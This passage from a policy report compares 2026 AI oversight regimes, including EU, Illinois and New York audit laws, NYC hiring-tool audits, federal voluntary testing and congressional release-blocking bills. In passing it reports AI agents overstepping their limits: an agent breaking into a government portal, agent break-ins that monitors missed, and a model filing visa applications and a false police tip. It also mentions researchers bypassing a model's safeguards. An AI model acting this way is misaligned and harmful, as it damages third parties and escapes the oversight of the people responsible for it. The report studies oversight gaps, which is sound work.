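The developer proposes both the risk limit and most of the tests of whether a model stays within it. Supporters of this approach point to how fast the field moves. Anthropic made three major releases in ten weeks while most of Europe's AI standards were still unfinished. A company can add a tier for a new danger within weeks. The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027.

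The developer also has to set its criteria in advance. CSET sees this as a real constraint because it makes it harder for a company to raise its risk tolerance when a profitable model is ready. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the Code will make the leading companies' practices safer.

Critics can answer that a limit set in advance may still be too high. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that would help a trained team improve a known pathogen. One sets its next tier at "gives significant help to a trained team" and must add safeguards. The other sets it at "replaces a leading weapons scientist" and can release the model as it is, though both have followed their frameworks. A company can also revise its framework shortly before a release if it records the reasons and shows the new version to the AI Office.

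The companies also influence what counts as good practice. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as best. Its "state of the art" has to go further, but companies do much of the research that defines it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in a late draft of the Code with what leading companies were already doing voluntarily.

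Outsiders have little chance to object to a lenient limit. Developers only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

The disagreement is ultimately about whether the AI Office can tell a lenient limit from a reasonable one. Schuett and colleagues argued for open principles on the assumption that the regulator would have the expertise to judge companies' practices. Unlike any company, the Office receives every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can ask the most lenient signatories to justify the difference. It can also run its own tests under Article 92 and may find that a model is more capable than its developer reported. But tests cannot determine how much risk Europeans should accept, and neither Article 55 nor the Code gives the Office a figure to enforce.

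## Independent audits required by law in Illinois and New York City

Illinois, like the European Union, lets the developers of the most capable models propose their own limits on risk. From 2028, the state will also require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer followed its own rules. Nobody has done one of these audits yet, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and researchers and state officials have examined how employers responded.

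### The developers that Illinois covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has $50 million in annual revenue must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need an audit.

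The Act covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants falls outside this definition.

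From 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. The Act requires thresholds but doesn't specify their levels. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

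Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt. An incident without injuries can count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

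### What the auditor checks and who reads the report

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that deals with frameworks. A developer violates this part if it breaks its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who finds a reassuring public summary of an alarming internal test result should therefore report the mismatch.

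In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, but the state doesn't accredit auditors. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

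Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require them to read it on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do their jobs. The auditor must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information reviewed.

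Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The law does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives signatories' frameworks unredacted.

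Only the attorney general can sue for violations. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers face them for skipping the audit, failing to report an incident, misleading the public or breaking their own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

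The Act doesn't let the state block a model because of a bad audit. From January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement lists the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, but not test results. Operating without one can cost the developer $1,000 a day.

### How the riskier model can pass

Suppose two companies test their models with the same 200 requests for help with biological weapons. Company A's framework allows release if the model gives harmful answers to no more than 10% of them. Its model gives 18 harmful answers, or 9%, and the company releases it. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test, that the right people reviewed the result and that the result was within the limit, so Company A has complied with its framework.

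Company B sets the limit at 1% in its framework. Its model gives six harmful answers, or 3%, but the company releases it to meet a deadline. The auditor reports a material deviation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Only Company B broke the law, even though its model gave a third as many harmful answers as Company A's.

A company can protect itself even better by promising nothing definite. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the Illinois law, quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can keep without consulting anyone. Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks a Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes a related objection to New York State's law, that punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks rewards those whose frameworks demand little. Schwab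 wants outside assessors to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, but concedes that this is hard because no authoritative standard exists.

A compliance audit can still uncover serious failures. It would catch Company B, and it could reveal that a company had skipped tests, switched off safeguards or never held a promised review. If a developer promises in its framework to read the transcripts of its hacking tests, an auditor can ask for evidence that it did. Anthropic's transcripts of such tests recorded the 2026 break-ins, but nobody noticed for months. Because frameworks are public, critics can also challenge Company A's 10% limit without waiting for an audit.

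Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Three technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It also defended the audit's modest scope, arguing that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. The reply is persuasive about the supply of auditors. But the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and time alone won't produce agreement on what those standards are for a frontier model.

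### California and New York State

California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, but neither requires an audit. DLA Piper sees little difference between the three laws apart from the audit requirement, though California and Illinois protect whistleblowers in ways that the RAISE Act does not.

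| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | New York's 2026 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Final version signed 27 March 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Not yet law at the end of July 2026 |
| Outside check on compliance | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Yearly verification, by accredited firms from 2029 |
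| State access to the full outside report | No report required | No report required | No explicit right | On request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both disclosure laws, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, acknowledge that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a company that barely uses them can comply by saying so. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also lets developers redact what they publish, on the same grounds as in Illinois.

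Disclosure shows outsiders what a company has promised, but not whether it has kept the promise. The attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework but first has to learn of the breach, perhaps from a whistleblower or after an accident. An auditor looks for breaches every year, even if nobody has complained.

New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement as part of the RAISE Act. According to the NYU centre, the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

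Two matching bills would restore outside checks. Senator Gounardes introduced New York State Senate bill 10373 (2026) in May, and New York State Assembly bill 11636 (2026) went to a committee on 29 July. They go further than Illinois. The new office would accredit verifiers, could withdraw their accreditation and could bar their employees from moving straight to a developer. The office and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report.

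Verifiers would also have to report where a framework is too unclear to check, whether the developer's redactions are justified, and whether its public statements conflict with their findings. Reporting unclear terms would expose a promise that a company "may" consult experts, but it would not help with Company A, whose 10% limit is clear.

President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Congress could still override all these state laws.

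### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

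The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

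American employment lawyers usually compare the ratio with 0.8. Under this "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb and not a law, a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.6 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Like a harm rate, an impact ratio is estimated from a sample. If the 30% and 50% rates came from 100 women and 100 men, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.42 to 0.86, so the true ratio might be above 0.8. With 1,000 of each, it would run from about 0.54 to 0.67. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, whose ratios would be very imprecise. This avoids misleading figures, but it leaves the smallest groups, often indigenous people, without a result.

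A good ratio doesn't show that the tool selects good candidates. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would reject many of the best candidates.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded to the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, with only 11 employers posting both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

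These counts don't show that the other employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two employers use the same scoring program. The first weights the score at 40% and the interview and experience at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the interview at 40% and the score and experience at 30% each, so it doesn't need one unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

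Outsiders can't see how much weight employers give these tools' output, so they can't tell whether an employer with no audit is ignoring the law or exempt from it. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The study may also have missed some employers that complied, because the students didn't submit applications and couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Most of the employers had also hired Cornell graduates, and businesses that hire mainly for lower-paid work may behave differently. But a job seeker would have had the same trouble finding the documents, and the law depends on job seekers using them.

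Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Hiring tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers may be withholding poor results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

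Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. If 100 employers audited their tools and half got poor results, 40 of the 50 with good results might publish them, while only two of the other 50 did. The public would then see 42 reports, fewer than 5% of them unfavourable. Employers have a financial reason to withhold poor results, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant sue them for discrimination. They might see a city penalty as the smaller risk, especially if the city is unlikely to notice that a report is missing.

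### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

The city relied mainly on complaints, but many never reached the right office. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test questions about hiring software, 75% of the calls were misdirected. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an account from a consultancy that works on such audits.

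The city had also examined 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditors' independence and the quality of their data. City staff had not followed their own enforcement manual or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review could have found the worst offenders, which published no audit at all, because both covered only companies that had published one.

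The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department was not receiving most of the test complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

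*Null Compliance* argues that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's office considers proactive enforcement lawful but rare. This disagreement may soon matter more, since Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

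### From many employers to a few developers

Illinois has largely avoided the problem of null compliance. Whether its law applies depends on a company's revenue and the computation used to train its models, so a developer can't avoid the law by changing how much weight people give to a model's output. Few companies are large enough to be covered, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone could notice if a well-known laboratory were missing. The computing threshold is harder to check from outside, so a company close to it might still dispute that the law applies.

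An Illinois auditor should also have better access to the technology, because Illinois makes the company that built the model responsible for the audit and requires it to open its records. Local Law 144 makes employers responsible instead. Most of them rent their software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's training data.

New York City's audits are better for comparing tools because every auditor calculates the same ratio. Illinois auditors will assess each developer against that developer's own framework, so two companies with very different standards may both receive favourable reports. *Null Compliance* recommends that future laws on hiring tools set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. The equivalent for frontier models would be a maximum level of risk, which is much harder to define and measure.

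Both laws give companies a reason to avoid embarrassing findings. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. The same fear may have kept some hiring audits private in New York City. A large developer in Illinois can't withhold its report unnoticed, because everyone will know one is required. But it can write a less demanding framework, redact more or look for a more agreeable auditor. The pressure on auditors to be agreeable may be greater than in New York City because they will have so few potential clients. If only five developers need audits, an auditor that loses one of them loses a fifth of its possible market.

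Whistleblowers may make up for some of this. A rejected applicant seldom knows how a hiring tool treated other people, but an engineer at an AI company may know that it skipped a test. Illinois prohibits retaliation against employees who report violations to the state if their jobs include responsibility for critical incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

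The Comptroller's findings are most relevant to the officials who will receive the Illinois reports. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, which should prevent the funding shortage that New York City cited. It will still need staff who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The city's staff overlooked potential problems in audits that employers had posted online, and Illinois officials will work from copies that the developers have redacted.

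## Voluntary federal testing in the United States

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test a model before release, but the government tests some models under agreements that companies can refuse. In 2026 the Trump administration added two more voluntary schemes: an executive order on models with strong hacking abilities and a safety pact with six AI companies.

### CAISSI and its agreements with developers

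The main federal tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its latest name fits a wider change in federal usage. *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) describes an order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the new term means AI.

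The centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing test results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre expanded these arrangements in May 2026. The new agreements also allow testing before and after release, as well as joint research.

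The government can contribute knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, an official who knows which step has delayed a particular weapons programme can test whether a chatbot would help with that step.

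Outsiders learn little about what the centre finds. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report published by ABC News, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell how many models the centre tests, what it tests them for or whether developers act on the results.

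The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as the centre's acting director.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities. It also required them to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies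 after consulting White House officials and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

European and state laws use training computation to identify the most capable models. The order instead uses measured hacking ability, so it can cover a small model that hacks well and leave out a large one that doesn't.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access to help them protect critical infrastructure. A bank, for instance, could use the model to find and fix security flaws in its software before criminals use a similar model to exploit them.

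The 30-day review period comes before the release to partners, so the public release may be later. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer that allows two days still complies with the order. Longer reviews would be hard to fit into current release schedules. Anthropic released three major models in about ten weeks in autumn 2026. Three full reviews would have taken 90 days, so some would have had to overlap.

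The "covered" designation means that a model has strong hacking abilities, not that it has failed a test. The order sets no score at which the developer must withhold the model or add safeguards. The scheme mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The benchmark does not measure whether a model would hack without being asked, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

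According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore can't use the order to create a licensing system, but Congress could still create one by law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so companies and citizens couldn't use it to sue over an unfair designation or the agencies' failure to test any models.

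### How voluntary the scheme is

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Participating companies can expect closer cooperation on security, but also more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results.

The government can also pressure companies in other ways. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both. The think tank considers the episode an implicit threat to every developer and argues that a programme is not truly voluntary if the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests.

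This is a reasonable concern, since a developer that has seen a competitor lose access to its market may feel it can't refuse. But with a threat, unlike a legal requirement, a developer can't look up which test result would lead to export controls, and nothing obliges officials to treat similar models alike.

Developers also have trouble finding out what the voluntary scheme involves. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't classified, but the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

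Officials discussed the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy. A company that hasn't seen the rules can't plan a release around them, while its largest competitors had a chance to comment on the draft.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

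There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. If developers had them, they could train their models on them, as Chinese companies can with their own question banks. Tasks based on real, unrepaired software flaws could also help attackers if published. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to score just below it.

Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking the NSA's benchmark for faults such as near-duplicate prompts. Golchin and Wetter could find these in AdvBench only because its prompts are public.

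Outsiders can't tell how precise the benchmark is either. Suppose it has 100 independent tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 60. A model with a true success rate of 55% would be covered nearly one time in five by chance, and a model with a true rate of 65% would not be covered about one time in eight. With 1,000 tasks and the same 60% threshold, both errors would be very rare. A developer told only that its model was not covered wouldn't know whether the test had 100 tasks or 1,000.

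Officials could publish the number of tasks, the scoring method and its error rate without revealing any task. They could also report how often the benchmark correctly classifies models whose abilities are known. None of this information would help a developer cheat. The EU offers a partial precedent, because its testing rules are public but its regulation lets officials hide their test questions from the developer.

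The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. AI test results are harder to publish safely because a detailed account of how a model broke into a widely used program might help an attacker, while crash data doesn't teach anyone how to cause a crash. Officials could publish a summary straight away and the details after the software's makers have fixed the flaw.

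There is much less reason to withhold the framework. Rules about deadlines, confidentiality and the choice of partners don't reveal any test tasks, and officials decided that the framework didn't need to be classified.

Secret testing can also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal computer systems could become a target if they collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

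### Separating the standard from the decision

Under the order, the NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentrates too much authority in one agency, because no outside experts could catch its mistakes. If the NSA set the threshold too high, for example, it would then find that few models needed attention.

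The federation proposes involving federally funded research and development centres, independently run organisations that do long-term work for the government. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. The Defense Department would designate some of them to assess the evaluation standards, but federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

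These centres could see classified material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have the necessary contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

The arrangement would protect the assessors better from pressure by developers than by the government. The centres rely on Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. The centres could catch a technical error, such as a grader that misreads results, but they might hesitate to embarrass a major client. If their findings were also classified, the public would have to trust two organisations instead of one.

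The federation also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Early access is valuable because it lets a company repair its systems before its competitors can. Published criteria would let a rejected hospital or bank see whether officials had treated it fairly. They would also be easy to adopt, because they would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

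### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' break-ins, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU's code of practice, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

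1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
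4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord covers more risks than the June order, and it applies during a model's training as well as after its release. Its auditor reports to the board, which makes it harder for senior people to claim they didn't know about a problem.

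But the text is only a page long, apart from the signatures, and it leaves the details to the companies. It doesn't specify which tests auditors should run, what qualifications they need or what failure rate would mean that a control isn't working. "Working" is also open to interpretation. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the PyPI break-in. An auditor who checked only that the monitor had read every transcript would have found it working, while one who tested it on realistic break-ins might not have.

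The accord also does not define "independent", whereas the Illinois law restricts auditors' financial interests and fees. Illinois requires a public version of the report, while under the accord the auditor reports to the company's board.

Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question still needs an answer.

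The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

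In early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. A timetable followed a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will hire external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies would therefore choose their auditors before finishing the standards that the auditors might use.

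### A reporting duty without a penalty

Trump also said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

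On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, none of which the department processed. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. The Force took a firmer tone in response, saying that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional".

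*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. Unlike the Illinois law, it set no deadline in hours or days and didn't define an incident. A company might still obey the White House to avoid trouble, but it would have to guess whether a harmless false form counted as an incident.

### CAISSI staff and the White House

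Three senior CAISSI officials would also move to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official told The Information that the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

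In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current employees, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that officials might change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

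The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership".

The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a test result. But the new arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the White House wants American companies to lead the world in AI and has promised not to burden them with regulation. An unfavourable finding about a leading company's model would be awkward for both aims. Some closeness is useful, though, because a warning about a dangerous model has to reach people who can act on it quickly. CAISSI could keep that benefit and ease the critics' concern by publishing its methods and findings again, so outside experts could check whether its conclusions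 followed from its tests.

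## Bills that would let the US government stop a release

No federal law gives officials a specific power to keep a dangerous AI model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. Several proposals in Congress would create such a power but differ on what officials would have to prove before using it.

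### Bills, drafts and outlines

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Some are introduced bills, while others are drafts or principles that their sponsors can still rewrite freely. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

| Proposal | Status | Who tests | What somebody has to show | Power to stop a model |
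|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Senate bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | The developer has taken part in testing | Release is illegal without taking part |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | House bill, July 2026; Trahan has since revised it | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency order |
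| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu, Moran) | House bill, July 2026 | Not a testing bill | An emergency, such as loss of control | Shutdown order from Homeland Security |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Reported in September 2026, without a text | Under negotiation | Officials judge the model unsafe | Yes, but the company can go to court |
| Cantwell framework | Principles, October 2026 | Government and third parties | The model meets federal standards | Undecided |
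| Anthropic draft | Leaked in October 2026; the company promised changes | Evaluators who need no licence | The government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Court order |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Outline in November 2026, then a discussion draft | Government evaluators | The model meets federal standards | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | New Senate bill in early December 2026 | Private verifiers | The developer has approval | Release is illegal without approval |

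### A compulsory test without a pass mark

The oldest of these bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), comes from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. They would have to give the department whatever it needs, which can include code, training data and the model's parameters.

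The department would measure how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help an adversary make weapons. The bill's list of dangers also includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, which would be very hard to detect in a laboratory test.

A developer that doesn't take part, or that withholds its model's parameters, may not release the model, even if it is harmless. If it does, it faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. But no test result blocks a release. The department sends the developer a report on the risks and recommends ways to contain them. A developer could learn that its model readily helps terrorists and release it the next day without breaking this law.

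The sponsors want the tests to supply evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend one to Congress, and it could propose licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis from a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, notes that the options even include nationalisation. Measuring first and setting limits later is reasonable when nobody knows where the limits should be, but in the meantime the bill would give the department no power to act on a bad result.

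Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after the agent break-ins, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

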